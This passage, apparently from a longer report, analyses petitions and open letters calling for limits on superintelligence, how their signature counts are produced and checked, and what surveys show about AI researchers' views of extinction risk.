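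ControlAI's statement asks for rules against "dangerous AI models" without defining them, so signers may have different systems in mind, such as superintelligence or a chatbot that helps people build weapons. People can also sign it by relying on the experts' warning, without judging for themselves how likely extinction is.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is much longer. Hardin (2026) announced it for the Future of Life Institute on March 4, in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, as a set of shared principles for a new movement. One of its 33 principles repeats the demand of the Statement on Superintelligence almost word for word. Others would ban AI systems that can copy themselves or resist being shut down, require labels on AI-generated content, deny AI legal personhood and allow criminal penalties for some executives. By December 5, 2026, 908 individuals had signed it, including Bengio,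 Bannon, Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind.

Supporters of such a long document may agree with some parts more than others. In a note attached to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the AFL-CIO's technology institute supports "the spirit" of the principles and agrees with the five headings above them. It then adds eight policies of its own, on topics such as collective bargaining, copyright and worker training, none of which concerns superintelligence. In a count of endorsing organisations, the institute is treated the same as a group that exists to prevent extinction.

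Ordinary people can support the declaration through Ekō. Ekō says in *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) that the people behind the declaration asked it to build "the largest public campaign on AI in history". It aims to collect one million signatures and deliver them to lawmakers, regulators and technology executives.

Ekō has used several wordings in this drive. The Human Statement asks people to support meaningful human control and states that people should be able to understand, guide and override powerful AI. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) calls on governments and companies to protect "human dignity, creativity, work and relationships" and to hold AI companies accountable. Both pages mention the goal of one million names. If the 340,000 figure combines signatures from both pages, the signers did not all agree to the same text. Neither short text includes the prohibition on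 superintelligence, which appears in the linked full declaration.

Ekō also asks each signer to pass the petition to three people they trust. Its page shows how one signature could lead to three more, then nine, then 27. If every person signed and found three new people, a single signature would grow to more than a million in thirteen rounds. Real chains usually die out, because most people who receive such a link ignore it. Suppose that a share *q* of the invited people sign, and that each of them also invites three people. One signature then leads to an average of 3*q* new ones in the next round. As long as 3*q* is less than 1, the expected total from one original signature is

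1 + 3*q* + (3*q*)² + … = 1 / (1 − 3*q*).

If one in ten of the invited people signs, every ten original signatures lead to about four more. More than a third of those invited would have to sign for the chain to keep growing. Ekō therefore needs other ways of reaching people, such as emails to those who signed its earlier petitions.

### Team Human and its promised delivery

In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, an October issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) introduced Team Human as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Its two-sentence statement warns that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it and calls for the slowdown.

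Team Human's website gives much more detail than the two sentences people sign. The campaign wants governments to track the specialised chips that companies use to train advanced AI, much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. It also wants the United States, China and other major countries to slow down together, with an international watchdog like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Signatories do not have to endorse any of these measures.

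Team Human addresses its demand to governments because it thinks no AI company can stop on its own. The 2023 pause letter had asked the laboratories themselves to stop. According to Team Human, the heads of all four leading AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown by September 2026, but any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Team Human therefore thinks the public has to persuade governments to impose the slowdown that the companies say they want.

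Team Human's prominent supporters are YouTube creators, much as the pause letter's were scientists. Mark Rober, who makes science and engineering videos, has 83.1 million subscribers, and the animation channel Kurzgesagt has 25.6 million. Team Human says its creators have more than 300 million subscribers combined. That total suggests how many people an appeal might reach, but it counts someone who follows five of the channels five times, and subscribing does not involve signing anything. If one subscription in a thousand led to a signature, Team Human would collect about 300,000, nearly as many as Ekō.

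The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn of 2026. The sign-up form asks for a postal code so that the organisers can send each American signature to the right member of Congress. It is unclear whether the signatures have been delivered. No headline in its *AI Safety Newsletter* up to November 24 mentions a delivery, but the newsletter may have covered it in a short item, or the organisers may have planned it for December.

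### Petitions that few people signed

Campaigners rarely advertise petitions that failed to spread, so the famous totals make such petitions look more successful than they usually are. In 2026 Simon Guy Woolley started a petition on the UK Parliament's website, *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, which asked the British government to negotiate a worldwide agreement against superintelligence and a safe path for other advanced AI. Under the site's rules, the government responds to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers them for debate at 100,000. Woolley's petition had 63 signatures on June 3, 2026, three and a half months before it was due to close.

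ControlAI had by then announced that more than 100 UK lawmakers supported its statement on AI risk, which was more than the number of people who had signed Woolley's petition. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a ban on the same technology as Woolley's petition and has over a thousand times as many signatures. Differences in wording or nationality can't plausibly explain such a gap. The Future of Life Institute had staff, support from princes and television coverage, while few people probably ever saw Woolley's page.

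Some small American petitions did better. On Resistbot, a service for sending letters to elected officials by text message, anyone can write a letter for others to sign. On September 10, 2026, two users wrote letters supporting the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until safety standards are in place and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had 1,893 signers after fifteen days, and *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* had 645 after eight. Courtney wrote the second letter after reading that day that researchers at Anthropic had warned of extinction.

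A third letter, Resistbot's *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It's Too Late*, asks Congress for independent safety tests, legal liability for developers and a ban on AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves without approval. An account called Don't Destroy NASA Science created it on October 9. Ten days later it had 1,394 signers, 1,380 of whom had signed in the previous week. Resistbot lets users pay to have a letter texted to more people, at about $10 for every 160, which may be one reason a letter can gain signers so quickly.

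Resistbot's *POTUS must care for humanity and halt AI superhuman intelligence development* had 133 signers by October 3, one of the lowest totals among these petitions. The letter urges state governors and legislatures to demand an international halt because superhuman AI "will kill us all", which is one of the plainest statements about extinction in any of them. Its writer admits to not being an AI expert and mistakenly places Sam Altman at Anthropic.

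These letters are evidence that some people write and share petitions about superintelligence without a professional campaign behind them. They cannot show how common this is, because nobody has a complete list of small online petitions.

### Compared with petitions on other causes

A 2019 petition on the UK Parliament's website to revoke Article 50, the formal notice that Britain was leaving the European Union, collected about 6.1 million signatures, roughly one for every eleven people in the country. That is around 18 times as many as Ekō's AI petition and more than nine times as many as the four public AI statements combined, although people anywhere in the world can sign those statements.

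The comparison gives only a rough sense of scale. Parliament's website accepts signatures only from British citizens and UK residents, and petitioners can expect an official answer if enough people sign. A worldwide statement has billions of potential signers, but it has to reach them in many countries and languages, and no single government has to reply. Petitions on Parliament's website can still attract few signatures, as Woolley's did with 63.

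The Article 50 petition also had a deadline. Most of its signatures came within about two weeks in March 2019, when Britain was due to leave the European Union at the end of the month. The signers had been arguing about Brexit for three years, and the petition asked for one decision that the government could take at once. People who fear superintelligence have no such date, so those who support a prohibition can put off signing.

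Even without the 5,000 signatures from Ekō, the Statement on Superintelligence has more than seventeen times as many as any of three other Future of Life Institute letters on the same platform. The institute's letter for a United Nations ban on nuclear weapons has 3,789 signatures, and a 2022 letter against nuclear escalation in the Ukraine war has 998. A 2024 letter with The Elders, a group of former world leaders, covered climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI together, and has 2,672.

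The seventeenfold difference in signatures does not measure how the public's fear of superintelligence compares with its fear of nuclear war. The letter on the nuclear ban is written in the name of scientists, which leaves most people out. The institute is also best known for its work on AI, so people who worry mainly about nuclear weapons may sign petitions elsewhere.

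## How a signature count is produced and where it goes wrong

Nearly all the totals in the previous section come from the organisers, most of whom say little about how they arrive at them. The Future of Life Institute does describe its checks, so its Statement on Superintelligence is a useful example. Suppose this was the petition that Ruth, the bus driver in Leeds, signed. Her signature must pass through several stages before it is added to the total, and errors can enter at each stage.

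### How people reach the form

Ruth found the statement through her sister, at no cost to the Future of Life Institute, and many others heard about it from the press. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, an October 2025 newsletter with more than 60,000 subscribers, asked readers to sign and share the link. It also promoted a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations on why people should sign. Subscribers to a newsletter like this have often worried about AI for some time, so a mailing can produce a burst of signatures without changing anyone's mind.

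Campaigners can also pay for advertisements to find signers. Ekō's *Real Life Beats Fake AI* (2026) is little more than a sign-up form for the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its web address contained tags for Google video ads and the campaign name "us_fli_aideclaration". Organisers use tags like these to track which advertisement brought each visitor, so somebody was probably paying to show Americans video ads that linked to the form. The tags do not show who paid, how much they spent or how many viewers signed.

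Ekō needs many visitors because it wants a million signatures, which it says would give it "a powerful public mandate". Ekō's *Pro Human Declaration* describes the goal as "getting one million people" to back the declaration. A million signatures would represent fewer than a million people if anyone signed twice with different email addresses. Ekō had about a third of the million signatures in September 2026. How soon it collects the rest will depend on how much it spends on recruitment and how many people agree with the declaration.

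### Checks on each signature

Ruth types in her name and email address. Ekō would also have asked for her country. The Future of Life Institute says every signature it publishes goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and a review by a member of its data vetting team.

Email verification usually means that the site sends Ruth a message and counts her signature only if she clicks a link in it. Her click shows that somebody can read mail at that address, but not that the person is called Ruth, lives in Leeds or has no other address. A duplicate filter can easily catch a second signature from the same address, but one from a different address is harder to catch. A filter that rejected repeated names would also reject the second of two real people called John Smith. A reviewer can spot a head of state who is unlikely to have signed, but has little chance of spotting an invented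 person with an ordinary job.

The institute also labels some signatures "verified", which means that its staff have contacted the signer directly or that the signer has publicly declared online that they signed. Either is good evidence that a signature is real. Staff can do this for a few hundred famous people, but doing it for 70,000 unknown ones would take an enormous amount of work, so the email check is probably the main safeguard for somebody like Ruth. Ekō's sign-up pages do not describe any checks, though Ekō may still make them.

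The next step is to add signatures collected by partners. The statement's total of 71,390 includes 5,000 that Ekō collected. The institute does not say whether it checked Ekō's list against its own, and such a round number looks more like an estimate or a partial tally than a count from merging the lists name by name. If all 5,000 people had also signed on the institute's site, the actual number of signers would be 66,390. The published total is therefore less precise than it looks.

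Different petitions can have signers in common. The British prime minister's old petition website, for example, collected more than 12 million signatures from over 5 million email addresses between 2006 and 2011, an average of roughly two per address.

### The false names of 2023

The Future of Life Institute learned how much these checks matter when it published the pause letter in March 2023. It had shared the letter in advance under an embargo, an agreement not to publicise it before a set time. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the letter got onto social media early, and people "maliciously added" false names before the institute was ready.

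Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list. Altman's name was the more surprising, because he seemed to be asking his own company to stop work. For *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, the journalist Brandon Gorrell asked the institute about both names. Anthony Aguirre, one of its leaders, replied that the signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then appeared again, as did the rapper Ja Rule's. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also found people impersonating Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

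The institute kept accepting signatures but stopped adding them to the public list until its staff could catch up. By March 31, it said that all the names at the top of the list were genuine.

A handful of false names barely changes a total in the tens of thousands. But the pause letter relied heavily on its famous signers, and several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they no longer trusted the list. Because the pranksters chose names that everyone would notice, the episode is little evidence of how many ordinary false names get through, and those are the ones that could inflate a petition's total.

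It also produced conflicting totals. Gorrell saw just over 1,100 names on display. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signatures on March 31, while Vice reported more than 30,000 in the same week. The institute claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which would add up to more than the Reuters total unless many people were both. The lower figures probably count the names on display and Vice's figure all the signatures received, but none of the reports explains which it used.

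### How the Statement on Superintelligence grew

The institute's pages show only the latest total, so readers have to trace the statement's growth through dated reports. On launch day, October 22, 2025, The National (2025) reported more than 1,500 signatures and The Daily Beast more than 2,000. Both figures were probably from early in the day, because the institute was announcing more than 15,000 by the evening. Turning Point USA, a conservative group, soon reported more than 29,000. Within days of the launch, thezvi gave 32,214, and the Center for AI Safety then reported over 50,000.

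The institute's October newsletter put the total at "almost 65,000", which its headline rounded up to "over 65,000". The newsletter seems to have gone out about nine days after the launch, since it said readers had three weeks left before a November 21 deadline. On July 26, 2026, nearly nine months later, the statement's website showed 71,390.

On these figures, about nine tenths of the signatures arrived in the first nine days, an average of roughly 7,000 a day, compared with about 24 a day from then until July. If the institute added Ekō's 5,000 signatures after October, its own form gained only about five a day in that later period. In February, during this slow period, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced a large advertising campaign, on which the institute was prepared to spend up to $8 million to rally Americans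 behind AI regulation. This series does not show that the campaign led many of them to sign the statement.

But the institute has also published a much higher figure for the same statement. A list of open letters on its main website showed 134,015 signatures on June 17, 2026. The same number appeared on August 3 beside the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The statement's own site showed 71,390 between those two dates, so growth cannot explain the difference of 62,625 signatures. Neither site explains the difference, so it is not evidence of error, cheating or hidden support.

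The second counter makes the growth series uncertain. If 134,015 is the right total and the October newsletter counted signatures in the same way, slightly less than half of the signatures arrived in the first nine days. Both counts show the early burst, but only the lower one shows a long quiet period afterwards.

The pause letter seems to have followed a similar path. If Vice's figure of more than 30,000 is right, the letter collected over 90% of its signatures in its first week, since its total more than three years later was 31,810.

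### Why most petitions grow early or not at all

Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013), three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, found the same early burst on a much larger scale in *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*. They used a program that visited the British government's petition website every hour from August 2011 to February 2013 and recorded the number of signatures on each of 19,789 petitions, which together collected about 7.3 million.

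Half of the petitions had only one signature. Four percent reached 1,000, 0.7 percent reached the 10,000 needed for an official response, and 0.1 percent reached the 100,000 needed for a parliamentary debate. Petitions that had 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours.

Yasseri and colleagues described this growth with a simple model. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of signatures *t* hours after a petition opens. In the next hour the number becomes

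*N*(*t* + 1) = *N*(*t*) × (1 + *μ* × *r*(*t*)).

Here *μ* measures how appealing the petition is, and *r*(*t*) measures how well petitions of that age spread across the website. The value of *r* fell to 0.1 percent after ten hours. If it had stayed the same, each signature would have kept bringing in new ones at the same rate and the total would have grown exponentially. A petition with 10,000 signatures and a *μ* of 1 gains 5,000 signatures in the next hour when *r* is 50 percent, but only ten when *r* is 0.1 percent.

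*Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2017), a later version of the study, added about 1,800 petitions from the White House website, where *r* took 30 hours to fall to the same level. The researchers also tested an older idea from economics and sociology, that support for a cause follows an S-shaped curve. On that view, support builds slowly from a few committed people, then speeds up once enough others have joined. These curves fitted the petitions worse than the model of fading attention did.

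Yasseri and colleagues think the explanation is how people hear about petitions. About half of the visitors to the British site came from Facebook or Twitter, where a post soon drops out of sight and people who miss it rarely go looking for it. Signing takes so little effort that many people are willing to do it as soon as they see the request. An organiser's main problem is therefore to reach those people during the short time the petition is spreading.

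This explains the general shape of the growth in signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence, but not its speed. The 15,000 signatures on launch day were about a fifth of 71,390, and the total kept climbing quickly for more than a week. The institute's publicity probably helped, because each new article, email or video could start another burst of signatures after the previous one faded.

A deadline can also bring attention back. *The Message or the Messenger?* (2017) plotted the daily signatures on 3,682 petitions and found a clear spike just before a 30-day deadline. Some successful German petitions also collected most of their signatures late. Signatures usually come in fast at first and then decline over a long period, but organisers can sometimes change this pattern.

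Targets also seem to affect signature counts. Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website*, studied 8,326 petitions on the older British site, where 500 signatures earned an official response. About 6 percent reached 500, half of them within two days. After that, people appeared less eager to add their names, and petitions on the newer site likewise tended to stop growing soon after 100,000. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) suggests this is because organisers campaign less once they have reached the target and potential signers think the petition has already succeeded. Ekō's count could slow in the same way after a million, even if just as many people agreed with the petition as before.

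The 2019 study covered 2015 to 2017, when the British government's site accepted 10,950 petitions. Of these, 64 percent received fewer than 100 signatures, while the ten largest took 30 percent of all signatures. About 4.4 percent reached 10,000 signatures and 0.6 percent reached 100,000. Success was more common than in the earlier data, but these figures exclude the roughly two thirds of submitted petitions that the site rejected. By these standards, 71,390 signatures is an unusually good result, though people anywhere in the world could sign the statement.

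### A total that can only rise

A petition's signature total is the number of signatures added since it opened minus the number removed. Usually very few are removed. The Future of Life Institute gives an email address for correcting signatures, but few signers who change their minds are likely to remember the petition, find the address and write to it.

If a petition collects 60,000 signatures in its first month, 600 in its second and 6 in its third, its total rises to 60,600 and then to 60,606. The organiser can truthfully announce a new record every month, although the number of new signers has fallen by 99 percent twice in a row. A poll that asks the same question every month can show a loss of support that the petition's total would hide, because a poll result can go down.

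Slow growth in a signature count is also poor evidence that people have stopped caring. People who have signed can't sign again to show that they are still worried. The organisers may already have reached most of the people who were easy to find, and journalists rarely write about the same statement twice. The slow growth after October 2025 could therefore reflect falling support for a prohibition or just a drop in the number of people who saw the link.

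### What organisers could publish

Readers could learn much more from a total if the organiser published these figures with it:

- the number of new signatures each day or week, and the number of withdrawals
- the number of signatures received, and how many failed the email check, the filters or the human review
- the exact text that people signed, with a separate count for each version
- the number of signatures from partner organisations, and whether anyone removed people who had signed both lists
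- the number that came from paid advertising, from mailing lists and from people who found the petition in other ways
- the number of people who saw the request, as far as the organiser can measure it
- the signers' countries
- the date of the count, and an explanation if another page shows a different one

None of this would reveal signers' names, and organisers probably already have much of it. Ekō asks each signer for a country, and the links on its sign-up pages carry a different label for each version of the petition. It could use those labels to see which version brought in the most people, and the tags on its video advertisements to estimate how many signatures came from paid advertising.

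## What AI experts and company employees have signed and said in surveys

Readers of a mass petition learn almost nothing about the people who signed it. Researchers and company employees usually sign with their job titles, so readers can check who they are and decide how much weight to give their judgement. A few hundred such names may be better evidence about the danger itself than 340,000 unknown ones. But like a petition, a list of experts doesn't show how many people read the text and declined to sign, so finding out what share of experts agree requires a survey.

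### One sentence about extinction

The early statements were modest. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter encouraged research. In January 2017 the institute brought researchers, economists, lawyers and others to a conference at Asilomar in California, where they drew up 23 principles for developing AI. Each principle needed the support of at least 90 percent of the participants. One was that people should prepare for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to the harm they expect. The institute counts AI and robotics researchers separately from other signatories, which few petition organisers do, and reports that 1,797 researchers and 3,923 other people have signed the principles.

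Hundreds of AI experts and other well-known people signed the Statement on AI Risk, published on May 30, 2023. Its single 22-word sentence reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested using one sentence instead of a long letter so that more people could agree with it.

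The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This verified the signatories' identities but not their expertise. More than 100 professors of AI signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, as did the musician Grimes.

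The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed along with the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and the co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. Meta was the most conspicuous absence, and the Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that none of Meta's leaders had signed.

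The sentence gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can sign it alongside someone who puts it at 90 percent. It also proposes no remedy, which allowed company heads to sign it and go on building more powerful systems. Timnit Gebru objected to hearing such warnings from people who had put billions of dollars into these companies. Other critics suspected the companies of making their products look more powerful than they were. That suspicion applies less to the professors, most of whom had no AI product to sell.

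### Red lines for governments

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. The signers urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning limits that no developer or user of AI may cross, and to set up strong means of enforcing them. They warned that AI might soon far surpass human abilities, and they listed dangers such as engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children. They left it to governments to decide where the lines should be.

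The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists signers with their jobs and employers. The initial signers include the founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a Swedish member of parliament. A regional manager at a furniture company signed later, so the organisers evidently did not require expertise in AI.

At least 38 of the initial signers worked for leading American AI companies: 26 at Google or Google DeepMind, eight at Anthropic and four at OpenAI. The three chief executives who had signed the extinction sentence in 2023 were not among the prominent names at the launch. Their absence is unsurprising, because the call could lead to binding limits on their products, whereas the 2023 sentence carried no obligations.

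### More than a thousand employees

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable systems, signed a statement in much larger numbers, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers write that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated.

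This is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of the signers and said they did not want a pause.

The statement does not mention extinction either. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thought this was clever because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI accused the signers of "softpedaling" and pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean the security failures that companies already have, or machines that replace humanity. Comments by the signers support both readings. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while his colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping and looked forward to a future with many superintelligences.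 The total is therefore a count of employees who want the option of slowing down, an unknown number of whom fear extinction.

Only employees of frontier companies could sign, but the organisers seem to have interpreted "employee" broadly, since the list includes a consultant to Anthropic and a manager at the OpenAI Foundation. It also includes recruiters and sales staff, who may know little more than the companies' customers about the technical risks.

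*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user made on the day it came out, shows 1,134 signers. Of these, 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous and gave only an employer. The website later listed 1,171. By July 30 there were 1,273 verified signers, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and the total later passed 1,300. Outsiders can look up the named signers but have to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones.

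Meta had been missing before, but this time its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, and so did 61 of his colleagues on the first day. The obvious missing company was now xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had become part of SpaceX. Amodei signed again, but Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were not among the prominent people at the top of the list. Their absence is not good evidence that they opposed the statement. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, as did Anthropic, and a Google scientist who signed noted that Hassabis had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

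At least 20 employees signed both this statement and the call for red lines, including Gao and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic.

### What share of the staff signed

The companies do not publish a headcount for this purpose, so any estimate has to rely on rough staff numbers. On the day the statement appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Trask took staff numbers from LinkedIn and searched the list of signers for each company's name. thezvi reprinted the results.

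| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The number of signers is the more reliable figure in this calculation, but it isn't exact, because a text search also finds a company's name when somebody mentions it in a comment. akrolsmir's copy from the same day has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, which gives a combined share of 4.0 percent.

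The LinkedIn headcounts are less reliable. Some people still list a former job as current, some contractors list the company as their employer, and others have no profile. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) put Anthropic's staff at roughly 5,000 in June, about a tenth below the LinkedIn figure. Using that headcount raises Anthropic's share from 9.8 to 10.9 percent.

The share of Google DeepMind employees who signed is probably below 1.9 percent. The headcount of 10,219 appears to cover only DeepMind, but many signers gave their employer simply as Google, and at least one worked in its cloud business. The signers would be a much smaller share of all Google employees, perhaps one in a thousand. Trask left out Meta, most of whose employees don't work on advanced AI.

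People also kept signing after Trask made his count. On the first day, 93 percent of the signers came from these three companies. If that share held when the total reached 1,300, about 1,210 of their employees had signed, or 4.6 percent of the LinkedIn headcount. If the combined headcount is also off by up to a fifth in either direction, the share could be anywhere from 3.3 to 5.8 percent. Overall, roughly one in 20 employees signed across the three companies, and about one in nine at Anthropic.

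These shares include all employees. The share among senior researchers must be higher, since, as thezvi observed, far more than 4 percent of the best-known people signed. Not all of the other 95 percent refused to sign. Some may never have seen the statement, and others may have agreed with it but not wanted their employer to see their name on it.

### A statement against one company

In November 2026, when Anthropic was about to go public, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses the company of warning about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds its own more capable successors, while racing to build it first. It also accuses Anthropic of using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges. The signers conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Anthropic has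 long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front.

Anyone can sign the statement by entering a name and email address and then confirming by email, so it is partly a petition. About 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19, one day after the launch (Frank 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*). The Center for AI Safety counted over 1,000 by November 24.

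Prominent signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal. Hart is an economist and Glashow a physicist, so their prizes are not evidence that they know how AI companies manage risk. Several signers run campaigns against superintelligence, including Soares, Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

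Other signers want nearly the opposite. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) points to Guillaume Verdon, who under the name Beff Jezos became a leading voice of a movement for faster AI development. The philosopher Émile Torres, who had argued against the 2023 statement on extinction, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents this "rare coalition" as a strength. The range of views makes the criticism of Anthropic harder to dismiss as the view of one camp, but it also means that these thousand signers can't all be counted as people who fear extinction.

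Some of the signers had joined Amodei in signing the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Hendrycks's organisation published in 2023. The new statement's website listed roughly 90 signers at its launch. They did not include Hinton or Bengio, the most famous scientists on the 2023 list, or anyone who gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta as a current employer.

### What 2,778 researchers said in 2023

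The largest survey of AI researchers about extinction comes from Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts. In the autumn of 2023, they invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues, such as the NeurIPS conference. They received answers from 2,778 people and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

To keep the survey short, each respondent received a random selection of the questions. The question about extinction had three versions, and different respondents saw different versions at random. The groups should otherwise have been alike, so comparing their answers shows the effect of the wording.

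| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future advances in AI, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. The means are much higher because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. A campaigner could therefore accurately report the survey's result as either 5 percent or 19 percent.

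Researchers asked about extinction through loss of control of advanced AI gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about AI causing extinction by any route, even though the first is one case of the second and so cannot be more likely. This is probably because a specific cause is easier to imagine than a general one, and people tend to judge what they can imagine as more probable. The result suggests that many researchers did not have a settled number in mind and produced one when they read the question.

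All three versions also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so none of the figures is a probability of extinction alone. A researcher who expected humanity to survive under machine control could still give a high answer.

Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet about 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Someone who expects AI to turn out well can still consider a 5 percent chance of disaster a priority, which helps explain how people can build AI for a living and also sign a statement about extinction.

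Wording changed the researchers' forecasts of progress even more. Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead of every task, the forecast gave an even chance only by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation consists of tasks.

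The survey is now mainly of historical interest because the respondents answered before the systems of 2024 to 2026 existed, and their views were already changing quickly. Their forecast of 2047 was 13 years earlier than that of a similar survey a year before.

### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

About 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part. This creates a risk of nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from people who do not. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about its future than those who find the subject silly.

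A formula shows how large the error could be. Let *r* be the share of invited people who respond, *p* the share of respondents who hold some view, and *q* the share of nonrespondents who hold it. The share of all invited people who hold the view is

*a* = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*.

Suppose 40 percent of respondents see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster. If the same share of nonrespondents agree, the figure for everyone is also 40 percent. If only 20 percent of nonrespondents agree, it falls to 23 percent, and if 60 percent do, it rises to 57 percent. Having 2,778 responses doesn't correct for any difference between respondents and nonrespondents.

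Grace and her colleagues tried to limit self-selection by revealing little about the survey's subject in the invitation, so that people could not easily choose to take part because of their opinion on extinction. They also paid participants, which gave people without strong opinions a reason to answer. These precautions make a large bias less likely but cannot rule it out. The problem is worse for a signed statement, because its organisers hear only from people who agree with it.

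Choosing which experts to survey is hard because each group with a plausible claim to expertise may also be biased. Researchers who publish AI papers know how the systems work, but most of them study narrow technical problems and have no special training in forecasting or in how societies respond to new technology. Company employees see unreleased systems, but their salaries and shares depend on AI. Safety researchers have thought longest about extinction, but many chose their career because they already feared it.

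In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that showed how much estimates of AI risk depend on who is asked. It compared the forecasts of AI specialists with those of superforecasters, people who had predicted events unusually accurately in past competitions. The median specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

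Superforecasters have a better record on questions about elections or wars, where results arrive within months, than on AI. In the same tournament, they gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI reached it in July 2025, so both estimates were much too low, especially the superforecasters'. This is some reason to distrust their low estimate of extinction risk, though people can underestimate AI's abilities and still be right about its dangers.

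### Newer surveys of experts and staff

The institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Because the panel surveys the same people repeatedly, it can measure changes in their views, which neither a petition nor a single survey can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026.

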